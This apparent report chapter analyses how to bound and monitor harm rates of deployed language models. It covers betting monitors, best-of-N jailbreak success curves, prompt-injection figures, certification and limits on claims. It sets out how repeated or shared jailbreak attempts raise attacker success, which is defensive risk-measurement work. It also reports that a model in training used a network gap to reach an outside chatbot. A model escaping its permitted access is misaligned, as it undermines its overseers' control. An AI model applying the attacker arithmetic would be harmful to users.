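A developer may prefer to leave the system alone until there is good evidence that it has become worse. If the developer checks an ordinary 95% bound every day, a false alarm is almost certain within a year. *Anytime-valid* methods limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the developer looks.

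One way to build such an alarm is to place imaginary bets. Suppose the acceptable harm rate is 1 in 1,000. The monitor starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by about 10 after each harmful response, reduces it by 0.9% after each harmless one, and raises the alarm if the stake reaches 20. If the harm rate is at the limit, gains and losses cancel on average, and by Ville's inequality the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the harm rate has risen to 1%, the alarm typically sounds after a few hundred responses, two or three of them harmful.

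Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, build on a rule that Podkopaev and Ramdas published in 2022. It raises the alarm when

lower bound on the average rate since release > upper bound on the tested rate + tolerance

The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, with a chosen confidence, and requires no assumption about how the queries change. But the guarantee covers only false alarms, not how quickly the monitor detects a real problem. Because the rule averages over the whole period since release, it can be slow to react to late changes. Suppose the harm rate is 0.1% for a year and then jumps to 1%. If the tolerance is 0.1 percentage points and traffic is constant, the average takes 46 days to cross the 0.2% limit, and the alarm can come later still.

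The monitor also needs labels. Zhang and colleagues reduce the number by combining an automated judge with a small random sample that people check:

estimated rate = judge's rate on all responses + (people's rate − judge's rate) on the sample

Suppose the judge flags 0.6% of a week's responses. In a sample of 10,000, it flags 50. People who check the whole sample find ten harmful responses, all among those 50. The estimated rate of harm is 0.6% + 0.1% − 0.5% = 0.2%. This estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor, but with this sample its margin of error is about 0.12 percentage points. If a harm occurs once in 100,000 responses, a sample of this size would usually contain no cases.

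Monitors that need no labels detect changes in the data. Leong compared the latest scores from a safety classifier with earlier ones and correctly detected 87% of simulated changes. With a window of 100 prompts, detection took about 40 prompts on average. However, most of these changes replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, which is much easier to detect than a new failure on one prompt in 100,000. On mixed traffic like that of a real service, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent until Leong recalibrated the monitor. An alarm shows that the scores have changed, but the harm rate may be the same as before. The harm rate may also rise without any visible change in the scores.

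For a very large service, the speed of labelling limits a monitor more than the amount of traffic does. Suppose the acceptable rate of harmful responses is one in a million and the actual rate has risen to ten in a million. The betting monitor would need a few hundred thousand labelled responses to detect the rise. A service that gives a billion responses a day produces that many in less than a minute, but people who check 10,000 a day would need about a month to label them. By then the model would have given about 300,000 harmful responses.

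### Withholding answers until the evidence is good enough

Khosravi and Huo use the same betting idea to decide which answers to release. Their system bets separately on several confidence thresholds and releases an answer only if its confidence passes a threshold that already has enough evidence of safety. They tested it on medical and mathematical questions, in 16 settings that arranged the questions to be as difficult as possible for the methods. Over 160 runs, the error rate among released answers never exceeded the limit. Adaptive conformal inference exceeded it at some point in 135 runs, though that method doesn't guarantee staying below a limit at all times. But the stricter guarantee also meant that Khosravi and Huo's system released no answers in nine of the 16 settings.

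Kotte reports a similar result for a monitor of this type, which met the target in all 16 transfers. The monitor had to be told whether each answer was right, including the ones it withheld. Kotte proves that without such feedback, no method that releases any answers can guarantee their error rate under arbitrary change. An answer key provides this information for exam questions, but open-ended conversations usually have no key. Khosravi and Huo leave imperfect judges to future work.

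Even with perfect labels, these methods only limit the rate of failures, and any limit above zero allows a first failure. Khosravi and Huo's formal guarantee caps the rate at the chosen limit plus a margin that shrinks as the system releases more answers, so the guarantee is weakest at the start. An alarm can prevent many repetitions of a harmful medical answer, because a small share of the cases is enough to trigger it. If the harm is a working design for a weapon, the first case the monitor records may already be the catastrophe. A filter could block that response, but only if it gives a high danger score to a kind of response that may be absent from its calibration data.

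## When prompts are chosen to cause failure

Unlike the shift in queries during a flu season, an attacker's changes depend on how the model responds, so the mean harm rate is a very poor measure of the risk. In the earlier example with trigger prompts, the mean harm rate is below one in a million, but someone who has found a trigger prompt gets a harmful response half the time.

For that person, the relevant quantity is the highest harm probability within reach:

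attacker's chance per attempt = largest p(x) among the prompts the attacker can find

The prompts an attacker can find depend on effort and feedback. A combination lock with six dials has a million settings, and trying them blindly takes half a million attempts on average. If the lock clicks whenever a dial is in the right place, 60 attempts are always enough. A model that refuses some requests less firmly than others gives an attacker similar clues. The Gumbel-tail forecasts of the worst prompts don't account for such feedback.

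### Success against the number of attempts

OpenAI reports that its Astra model refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates don't show how much an attacker gains by repeating a request. If every request had the same 8.5% chance of success on each independent attempt, an attacker would need 26 attempts for a 90% chance of success, up from five with the older model. If Astra instead always answered the same 8.5% of requests and always refused the rest, repeating a refused request would never work.

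Plotting success against the number of attempts distinguishes these cases. One attempt at a given request succeeds with probability θ, the average of p(x) over the wordings the attacker tries. At least one of N independent attempts then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − θ)^N. The attack success rate, ASR(N), is the average of this probability over a set of harmful requests.

Anthropic has published figures of this kind for Claude Opus 4.6, according to VentureBeat. They cover prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. When the model worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, practically all attacks would have succeeded by then, so either some attacks were much harder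 than others or the attempts were not independent. With safeguards, 57.1% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts. In a restricted coding environment, none did, so the curve has to be measured separately for each way of using a model.

Differences between requests determine the curve's shape. For any single request, the chance that all N attempts fail shrinks exponentially as N grows. But the model answers the easy requests first, so the average increasingly reflects the hard ones and shrinks more slowly. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved that the average chance of failure falls in proportion to N^(−b) if the density of θ, a request's chance of success per attempt, is proportional to θ^(b−1) near zero. Under mild conditions, the reverse also holds. They found this pattern in earlier jailbreaking data on 159 HarmBench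 requests for every model except Llama 3 8B, which had answered every request within the permitted number of attempts and so had no group of very hard requests to slow its curve.

### Predicting many attempts from a few

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the same idea to forecast large attacks from small tests. They assume that θ varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β:

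density of θ = θ^(α−1) · (1 − θ)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

The beta function B(α, β) scales the density so that the total probability is one. To get the average chance that N attempts all fail, multiply this density by (1 − θ)^N and integrate over θ. The multiplication only adds N to the exponent of (1 − θ), so the integral is another beta function:

ASR(N) = 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

The formula has a simple interpretation. After N failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is α/(α + β + N). This falls as failures accumulate, because a request that has resisted many attempts is probably a hard one. For large N,

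1 − ASR(N) ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

For one combination of attack, model and judge, Feng and colleagues fitted α = 0.37 and β = 2.14. The formula then gives a success rate of 15% after one attempt, 77% after 100 and 90% after 1,000. The measured rate after 1,000 was 92.6%. Each tenfold increase in attempts divides the share of requests still unanswered by 10^0.37, or about 2.3. Risk therefore grows more slowly with further attempts when α is smaller, although one passage in the paper mistakenly states the opposite.

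To make a forecast, a tester counts the successes in n attempts at each request, finds the α and β that make those counts most probable, and extends the curve from the measured ASR(n):

predicted ASR(N) = 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) · (n/N)^α

Feng and colleagues tested this on the same 159 HarmBench requests, with three kinds of attack, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts at each request to measure the true curves. When they used 100 attempts to forecast the success rate after 1,000, the forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which substitutes each request's observed success rate for θ in 1 − (1 − θ)^N, was off by 12.04 points. If the first 100 attempts at a request all fail, this method predicts that every later attempt will fail too.

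The largest of the 12 errors was about six points, a forecast of 82.5% against a measured 88.6%. Nine forecasts were too low and two were too high, so a developer who relied on them would usually underestimate the attacker.

These cases were also easy to forecast. In all 12 combinations, more than 70% of the requests had succeeded after 1,000 attempts, and the small tests contained plenty of successes to fit. If a well-protected model refuses the first 100 attempts at every request, there are no successes from which to estimate α. The forecasts also covered only ten times as many attempts as the small tests.

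### Testing the assumptions

The Beta distribution's fit was acceptable in nine of the 12 combinations, borderline in one and poor in two. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tested it over a longer range, with up to 10,000 attempts at each of 400 AdvBench requests on two Qwen models with three and seven billion parameters. The exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, whereas it would have settled at a constant value if the power law held.

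Biroli proposes a different distribution, in which the logarithm of θ is roughly normal and extremely hard requests are rarer. Both distributions were fitted to at most 100 variations of each request and then used to forecast results for 10,000. Forecasts of the share of requests still unanswered were typically off by a factor of 1.2 with the new distribution, compared with 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other with the Beta. A Beta distribution that contains too many hard requests would make forecasts of success too low, which may be why most of the errors in the earlier test were underestimates.

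Some requests may never succeed. With stricter judging, up to 43 of Biroli's 400 requests resisted all 10,000 attempts. Feng and colleagues describe an extension for this case, in which a share π of requests has θ = 0:

ASR(N) = (1 − π) · [1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)]

If those 43 requests really are impossible, the curve levels off at about 89%. But 10,000 failures show only that θ is probably below about 1 in 3,300, so an attacker with a million attempts might still succeed on all of them. A developer can't tell from this test whether the curve levels off or keeps rising, and the difference matters most for attackers who can make the most attempts.

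The size of the test set also affects the curve. Once only the hardest request remains, the measured curve reflects that request alone, and failure falls exponentially. Other researchers had reported this change as a general pattern in jailbreaking, but Biroli attributes it to the limited number of requests. The same effect might explain why Llama 3 8B's curve is an exception.

Repeated attempts also magnify the judge's mistakes. Suppose a model never gives a harmful response, but the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000. After 1,000 attempts at each request, the test will report success on 63% of the requests. Judges do make such mistakes in practice. When people checked a sample of responses for Biroli, they found that only 14% of those flagged by one automated judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by another.

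All of these curves assume that attempts are independent. The experiments ensured this by drawing each variation separately, but a person can become more likely to succeed as they learn from refusals, or lose any chance of success if the developer suspends their account. For adaptive attackers, a tester has to repeat whole campaigns, count each campaign as a single trial, and plot success against the hours or money spent.

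### How many attackers succeed

Suppose 5,000 people attack a model, each making 1,000 independent attempts with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Each person's chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

so about 476 of them succeed. The expected number of harmful responses is slightly higher, at 500, because some people succeed more than once. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

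| Assumption | Attackers who succeed |
|---|---|
| Every attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance | about 476 |
| 1% of attackers pursue requests with a 1 in 100 chance, and the others' requests never succeed | about 50 |
| The developer stops each attacker after 100 attempts | about 50 |
| The first successful prompt works for everyone, and its finder publishes it | up to 5,000 |

The first two rows have the same average chance of success per attempt. Differences between requests reduce the number of successful attackers because more of the successes go to people who have already succeeded. With a fixed average, such differences can never increase that number.

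Sharing a successful prompt can have the opposite effect. On average, the first success comes after 10,000 attempts, when each of the 5,000 people has made only two. If one wording in 10,000 always works, the finder can publish it and everyone else can succeed on their next attempt. But if every wording works once in 10,000 times, publishing the prompt helps nobody, because the finder was just lucky with the response. A tester can distinguish these cases by repeating the successful prompt.

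For some harms, the finder can share the model's output instead of the prompt. A working weapon design is just as dangerous when someone copies it from a website as when the model writes it again. The number of successful attackers then matters less than the chance that anyone succeeds, which is practically 100% in this example.

### Limits that no prompt can exceed

A developer could avoid modeling attackers by showing that every possible prompt has a harm probability of at most ε. Over n queries,

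chance of at least one harmful response ≤ n · ε

This is called the union bound. It requires no assumption about the distribution of queries, and it holds even if an attacker chooses each prompt after reading the previous answers. For a 99% chance of no harm in a billion queries, ε can be at most one in a hundred billion.

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, prove a limit for every prompt in a narrow setting, where a company wants a chatbot to stay on one subject. Their system combines a capable general model, L, with a small guide model, G, trained only on text about that subject. L proposes an answer y to the prompt x, and the system releases it only if

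L(y|x) ≤ 2^(k · length) · G(y)

Here the length is the number of tokens in y, and k is a threshold that the company chooses. The system makes up to T proposals and declines to answer if none passes. In each round, the chance of releasing y can't exceed the right-hand side, because the system blocks any y that L makes more likely than that. Over T rounds,

chance of answer y, for any prompt ≤ T · 2^(k · length) · G(y)

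G never sees the prompt, so no choice of wording can raise this limit.

Emde and colleagues give the example of a service that handles ten requests a second, or about 315 million a year. If the company can tolerate one forbidden response a year, they suggest an ε of about one in a billion. With that ε, any particular forbidden response would appear at most about once every three years on average.

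However, ε limits the probability of each forbidden response separately. If there were a million ways of wording a forbidden answer, each with a limit of one in a billion, their total probability could be as high as 1 in 1,000, or 315,000 responses a year. Adding the limits for all forbidden responses would give a bound on p(x), but nobody can list all those responses. The certificate covers only a finite set of test responses, so it doesn't give the ε that the union bound requires.

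It also makes the system less useful at low values of ε. In a test on medical questions, Emde and colleagues used Llama-3-8B with a guide about a fortieth of its size. At an ε of 1 in 100,000, the system wrongly rejected about 15% of legitimate answers, and its score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. At an ε of 1 in 10 billion, the score fell to 47.7%. The ε in the ten-requests example lies between these two values, much nearer the second.

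The method protects best against responses on an unrelated subject, such as help with tax fraud from a health chatbot. Advice to take a dangerous dose of medicine is still medical text, and the guide may not distinguish it from safe advice. Because the guide isn't given the question, it can also accept an answer that fits a different question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year" when asked how often to shower. A general assistant has no single permitted subject, so the method gives it little protection.

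### Relying on the most cautious plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for a limit on the risk of harm in every context, without restricting the subject. They propose a guard that checks each action before an AI system carries it out. The guard has a list of theories about the world and uses Bayesian statistics to give each one a probability, which it updates as data arrive. Each theory predicts how likely the proposed action is to cause harm.

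A simple average of the predictions could drown out a correct warning from an unpopular theory. The guard instead uses the highest prediction among the theories that remain plausible. It ranks them by probability and keeps each one that has at least a share s of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. If s is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

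true chance of harm ≤ highest chance predicted by any theory the guard keeps

This holds simultaneously for all contexts and times, so an attacker can't escape it by choosing an unusual context. The proof resembles the one for betting monitors: the chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ.

Suppose three theories start with equal prior probabilities. After some data, their probabilities are 90%, 9% and 1%, and the chances of harm they predict are one in a million, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 5. For 95% confidence, s must be just below 1/60, so the guard drops the third theory and reports a limit of 1 in 1,000. For 99% confidence, s must be below 1/300, so the third theory stays on the list and the limit rises to 1 in 5.

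If the guard blocks every action with a limit above C, the union bound gives

chance of any harm in n actions ≤ δ + n · C

Even a perfect guard therefore needs an extremely small C for a large deployment. Bengio and colleagues tested their guards in a game with ten levers, where a reward above a certain level causes an explosion. A guard given the true theory still allowed frequent explosions when the permitted risk was 10% per move, because 25 moves at that risk carry a combined risk of 93%.

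The game had 1,024 theories with equal prior probabilities. 95% confidence would require s to be below about 1 in 20,000, but the guard rejected almost every action when s was very small. When s was large, the guard usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing harm. The theorem doesn't limit how overcautious the guard can be, and Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem.

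The assumptions are much harder to meet outside a game. The list must contain a theory that predicts the data correctly, and the developer must know a minimum for its prior probability to choose s. Someone must also specify what counts as harm and compute the probabilities of all the theories. A neural network could approximate those probabilities, but the guarantee doesn't cover its errors, and an AI system might learn to exploit them. Bengio and colleagues prove a version for independent data that doesn't require a known prior, but it holds only after an unspecified amount of data has arrived. For language models, the proposal is a research programme, and no developer can yet base a deployment claim on it.

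### The worst prompt or a model of the attackers

One view is that a claim about a deployment should assume someone will find the worst prompt. Attackers share their discoveries, and nobody can test attack methods that don't exist yet. A developer who assumes the worst also doesn't need to guess how many attackers there are or how long they will keep trying.

Under this assumption, though, general-purpose models usually fail. The UK government says that every system its AI Security Institute tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. If we check only whether a bypass exists, all of these systems fail, even those with better safeguards.

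The effort needed to jailbreak a model varies widely. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, the expert effort required rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, from minutes to several hours. Effort also varies by request within one model. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the institute's red-team leader, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had recently obtained hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours.

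The other view is that developers should put such measurements into a model of the attackers:

expected harm = Σ number of attackers × chance of success × gain × damage

The sum runs over groups of attackers with different skills and budgets. The gain is how much success raises an attacker's chance of causing the damage, compared with using other tools. Suppose 5,000 people would give up after ten minutes and five experts would each work for a month. Raising the required effort from ten minutes to six hours would stop most of the 5,000 but none of the experts. This would greatly reduce the harm from answers anyone could use, but hardly affect the harm that only the experts could cause.

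A draft severity scale from Anthropic for cybersecurity jailbreaks covers several of these factors. It scores how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily attackers can obtain it. In one example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then. Today every scanner detects it, so the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new and gets the lowest rating. A claim based only on the worst prompt would treat both cases alike. The scale gives ratings rather than probabilities, however, and it doesn't include the number of attackers.

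That number is among the hardest inputs to estimate, since no large public collection shows what real attackers try. The effort an attack requires can also drop. An attack that took an expert six hours to find can be copied in a few seconds once someone publishes it, and a forecast based on the six hours would then be far too low.

A long search that finds no successful attack is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Before releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic ran an external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours that found no universal jailbreak (a general way around the safeguards), as XOOMAR reports. If every hour were an independent trial, the rule of three would put the rate of discovery below about one in 333 hours. At that rate, 5,000 people who each spent an hour could still make up to 15 discoveries. The hours were not independent, so the real uncertainty is greater. The count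 of successful attacks also depends on who judges them. Shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model, but Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

Modeling attackers is the better way to estimate risk for harms that grow with the number of people who succeed, such as fraud, provided the developer also calculates what happens if a working prompt becomes public. If a single success could cause a catastrophe, the developer should assume that a determined group will find the worst prompt it can reach. Any claim that the deployment is safe then has to rest on what the group could do with the model's answer, and on safeguards that still work after the model has given it.

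## Whether open-ended use has a population to make claims about

A developer who announces that "fewer than 1 in 100,000 responses will be harmful" seems to be making a claim that is either true or false. A sceptic can argue that for a general-purpose model it is neither:

1. A harm rate is an average over a query distribution, so a claim that it is below some limit ε needs a distribution that someone has fixed in advance.
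2. A general-purpose model has no such distribution. Its users, their purposes, its tools and its system prompts keep changing, and releasing the model changes what people ask.
3. The developer could choose a distribution, such as last month's traffic or all business use, but no choice is more correct than the others.
4. The claim therefore has no definite content.

The argument applies only to averages, not to a limit on p(x) that holds for every prompt or to the adaptive methods whose guarantees hold for any sequence of queries. But nobody can yet prove a useful limit that holds for every prompt to a general assistant, and the adaptive guarantees are too weak for rare harm, so developers who want to describe ordinary use still need averages.

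### Release changes what people ask

If a bank predicts that an applicant may default on a loan, it charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes a default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, use this example to introduce predictions that change what they predict. They evaluate a model on the data that arise when that model is in use. Write D_θ(x) for the probability of prompt x while model θ is in use, and p_θ(x) for that model's harm probability. For a chatbot, their measure becomes

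harm rate in use = Σ D_θ(x) · p_θ(x)

Both factors depend on the model. Before release, a developer can measure the new model's harm probabilities only on queries that people sent to an older model, as OpenAI does when it replays old conversations.

The difference can reverse a result. In summer, 2% of the prompts to the assistant in the flu example are medical questions. If a new version halves the probability of harm on each of these, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, and changes nothing else, the mean harm rate on the old traffic falls from about 3 in 100,000 to about 2. But if the better answers attract more medical questions, until they make up 10% of traffic, the rate in use rises to about 6 in 100,000, double the old version's rate, even though the new version is at least as safe on every prompt.

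Perdomo and colleagues prove that this kind of feedback can settle down. If the loss function is well-behaved and small changes to the model have only small effects on the data, repeatedly retraining the model on its latest data leads to a stable point, where further retraining would return the same model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to any learning algorithm whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

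A stable point would supply the distribution that the sceptic says is missing, though the harm rate there could still be high. The framework also assumes that the same model always leads to the same distribution, regardless of when the developer releases it, which is doubtful for a chatbot because people gradually learn what it is good at and share tricks. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that adversarial attacks are also a response to the deployed model.

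A developer can also lower the harm rate without improving any answers. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning, where a model fits people's behaviour better, from steering, where it changes their behaviour. If the assistant became so unhelpful about medicine that people took most of those questions elsewhere, its harm rate would fall, but those people might get worse advice from another source.

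### Which group a query belongs to

The claim that no distribution is more correct than the others rests on the *reference class problem*. A case belongs to many groups, and its probability depends on which group we use. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a standard example. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, ten paid. Nine of the ten former boy scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is a Canadian former boy scout. The probability that he didn't pay is 99% if we treat him as a spectator, 10% as a former scout and 33% as a Canadian. Nobody has data on other Canadian former scouts.

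A deployment raises the same problem on a larger scale. A developer could estimate next year's harm rate from last month's traffic, all of last year's, or the first year of a similar product. In *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, Höltgen and Williamson (2024) tested such a choice by training models to predict Americans' incomes using data from either 2017 alone or 2014 to 2017. In the four largest states, the choice changed about 10% of their tuned models' predictions for 2018 by at least 10%. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, so it gave no reason to prefer either period.

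Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects every informative theory of probability, including those that don't define probabilities as frequencies. He distinguishes two questions, whether a case has a single true probability and which probability should guide us. He answers the first by treating all probabilities as conditional, so a case has a probability only *given* some description. On this view, a harm rate given last month's traffic is definite, but Hájek concedes that we still have to decide which description to act on.

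Roth and Tolbert are more optimistic about predictions made in large numbers. Two forecasts that differ greatly over a large share of cases can't both remain equally well supported, because the developer can test them on a sample of those cases. Suppose one forecast, based on topic, puts the harm rate for medical questions from hospitals at 1 in 100, and another, based on the type of customer, puts it at 1 in 10,000. If these questions make up 5% of traffic, the developer can draw a few hundred of them and see which forecast fits. At least one forecast must be wrong, and the developer can use the sample to correct it.

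This is a good answer for common harms in a service that is already running. It requires samples from the distribution in question. Roth and Tolbert assume these are available, but a developer doesn't have them before release. It also helps much less with rare harm. If the two forecasts were one in a million and three in a million, the developer would need millions of labelled responses from that 5% of traffic to tell them apart.

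### Prompts that nobody has sent before

A log of past use can't contain every future prompt, but it can show how much is probably missing. Good-Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the number of kinds of prompt that appear exactly once:

chance that the next prompt is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / prompts seen

This works because we can treat each prompt in the log as if it were new and check it against the rest. Its kind is missing from the rest only if that kind appears once in the log. The share of such prompts therefore estimates how often a new prompt will be of an unseen kind.

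Suppose a developer sorts a million logged prompts by topic, and 1,000 topics appear only once. The next prompt has about a 0.1% chance of being on a new topic. The log contains no evidence about the harm probability of those prompts, so

harm rate ≤ contribution of known kinds + chance of an unseen kind

Even if the model never fails on a known topic, this limit is 0.1%, or a million harmful responses a day if the model gives a billion responses a day.

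The result depends on how the developer sorts the prompts into kinds, which is the reference class problem again. If each exact wording counts as a separate kind, perhaps 900,000 of the million appear only once, and the limit is 90%. If the developer uses 20 broad categories, none appears only once, and the estimated chance of an unseen kind is zero. But a safe record in a broad category is weak evidence that the next prompt in it will be safe.

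The estimate also assumes that the next prompt comes from the same distribution as the logged prompts, so it can't predict how many new kinds of prompt will arrive after the developer adds a feature or enters a new country.

### The finite set of queries that will arrive

A harm rate can be defined by counting responses, so it doesn't need a distribution fixed in advance, contrary to what the sceptic's argument assumes. If a service gives 365 billion responses in a year and a fixed judge would label 400,000 of them harmful, the frequency is about 1 in 900,000, whether or not any distribution generated the queries.

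Höltgen and Williamson take a similar view of machine learning in general. They argue that no true distribution lies behind data about people, and that researchers should talk about actual populations instead. They show that a central theorem of learning theory hardly changes when restated for actual populations. They imagine all the cases, past and future, in an urn and count the possible samples. When the samples are large, only a small minority have an error rate that differs greatly from that of the remaining cases.

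The same counting applies to a safety test. If 1 in 1,000 of a year's responses is harmful, fewer than 5% of all possible samples of 3,000 of those responses contain no harmful ones. This requires no assumption about where the queries came from.

The claim about next year is therefore meaningful, but the developer can't yet sample next year's responses. Sampling requires a list to draw from, which survey researchers call a *sampling frame*. A developer's logs provide one for last year's responses, but no such list exists yet for next year's. The test cases come from before the release, and the counting argument can't show whether they are one of the misleading samples.

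If two of ten queries lead to harm, 56 of the 252 possible five-query tests (22%) include neither harmful query. If both harms involve a tool that becomes available only after the test, the actual test is certain to include neither. Höltgen and Williamson note that treating every possible sample as equally likely is an additional assumption, a form of exchangeability.

A definite frequency can also be a poor guide to the future. In their example, only three people out of millions have a certain very favourable financial profile, and two of them default on a loan. The frequency is two-thirds, but a bank would be foolish to refuse the next such applicant on that basis. Similarly, a model's harm rate for a customer who sent three prompts is definite but a poor guide to the future.

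### Personal probabilities

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti held that probabilities are a person's degrees of belief and that true chances do not exist. On this view, a developer can give a probability of harm in the next billion responses even if no query distribution exists.

De Finetti also explained why such a person can still speak of an unknown harm rate. If you consider an endless sequence of responses exchangeable, your probability for any particular series of n responses, k of them harmful, must have the form

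∫ r^k · (1 − r)^(n−k) dF(r)

where F is a distribution over rates r from 0 to 1. You therefore reason exactly as if there were a fixed but unknown harm rate r, with F as your prior, and test results update F in the usual way.

This gives the claim a meaning, but the answer now depends on the prior. Suppose two developers see the same million harmless responses. One treats all future responses as exchangeable with these and began with all harm rates equally likely, so the next response has about a one in a million chance of being harmful. The other believes there is a 5% chance that use will change after release and raise the harm rate to 1 in 1,000. For this developer the chance is about 51 in a million:

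0.05 × 0.001 + 0.95 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000051

More testing before release would reduce the first developer's figure but hardly affect the second's.

Both sets of beliefs are consistent, and de Finetti's theory gives no reason to prefer either. Hájek objects that theories this permissive avoid the reference class problem only because they don't explain why probabilities should guide our decisions. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that calling probabilities degrees of belief doesn't solve the problem, because we still need to know which facts should constrain those beliefs.

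A developer has only a few earlier releases to use as evidence about how use changes. Someone who started with no opinion and saw three releases without a major change should still give the next one a 1 in 5 chance of bringing one. Such a personal probability is useful for a decision if the developer publishes the prior and shows how the answer changes under other reasonable priors.

### Stating where and when a claim applies

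Makers of driverless cars specify the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. These conditions are called the car's *operational design domain*. Evidence from dry city streets supports a claim about driving on such streets, and people can understand that claim without a distribution over all possible driving.

A developer can restrict a claim about a language model in the same way. A pharmacy might state that its assistant, with the current model, system prompt and tools, will give at most ten million answers in Britain between January and March, and that at most 1 in 100,000 of them will recommend a dangerous dose. The claim allows up to 100 dangerous answers, and after March the pharmacy can check the claim against a random sample of the answers.

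Some developers already restrict who can use a model. OpenAI offers its strongest capabilities for cyber defence and the life sciences only to experts it has vetted, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The work of a few thousand vetted researchers is much easier to describe than that of the general public.

A restricted claim leaves out all other use. If it covers 60% of a general assistant's traffic, the overall harm rate could still be slightly over 40%, because the claim doesn't limit the rate in the other 40% of traffic. A developer might also choose a setting because the results there happened to be good. To guard against this, the developer can choose the setting before seeing the results and report what share of total use it covers.

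A *conditional* claim also states what must remain true for it to hold, for example that the harm rate will stay below 1 in 100,000 as long as medical questions make up less than 5% of traffic. The developer withdraws the claim when monitoring shows that the condition no longer holds. This fits Hájek's view that probabilities are always conditional. The condition has to be something people can observe without waiting for harm, which rules out conditions like "unless people use the model in unexpected ways" that would excuse any failure.

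A conditional claim doesn't show how likely the condition is to last. For the year as a whole,

chance of exceeding the limit ≤ chance that the condition fails + chance of exceeding the limit while it holds

If these chances are 10% and 5%, the developer can promise only an 85% chance of staying within the limit, however good the tests were.

Withdrawing a claim also takes time. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training used a gap in the company's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job only after 2.5 hours. A public service that gives a billion responses a day would give about 100 million in that time, and about 10,000 of them would be harmful if its harm rate had risen to 1 in 10,000. OpenAI can now stop the output of research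 jobs within 35 seconds of an order, but a person or an automated system still has to notice the problem and give the order.

### A tool that arrives after release

Suppose an assistant misstates an account number in 1 in 10,000 answers. Users usually notice the mistake before they pay. Then the developer adds a tool that lets the assistant send payments itself, and the same mistake sends money to a stranger. The tool brings new prompts, and it also makes harmful some outputs that the judge had correctly labeled harmless.

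The year's responses will still have a definite harm rate, but tests run without the tool cannot estimate it. A personal probability can allow for the tool only if the developer anticipated it. A conditional claim works well here because the developer knows when the tool arrives and can withdraw the claim until new tests are complete.

It works less well when customers connect their own tools, since the developer may not know what those tools do. OpenAI's capability ratings also depend on tools. OpenAI writes that its Astra model reached the company's highest level of cyber risk because it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". Testing it without those tools therefore wouldn't support a claim about customers who have them.

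### One customer with a million agents

A hypothetical service has a million ordinary customers, who each receive 1,000 harmless responses a day. A new customer then runs a million agents, which also receive 1,000 responses each day apiece. An error in this customer's system prompt makes 1 in 1,000 of these agents' responses harmful.

| Population | Average harm rate |
|---|---|
| All customers, counted equally | about 1 in a billion |
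| All responses | 1 in 2,000 |
| The new customer's responses | 1 in 1,000 |

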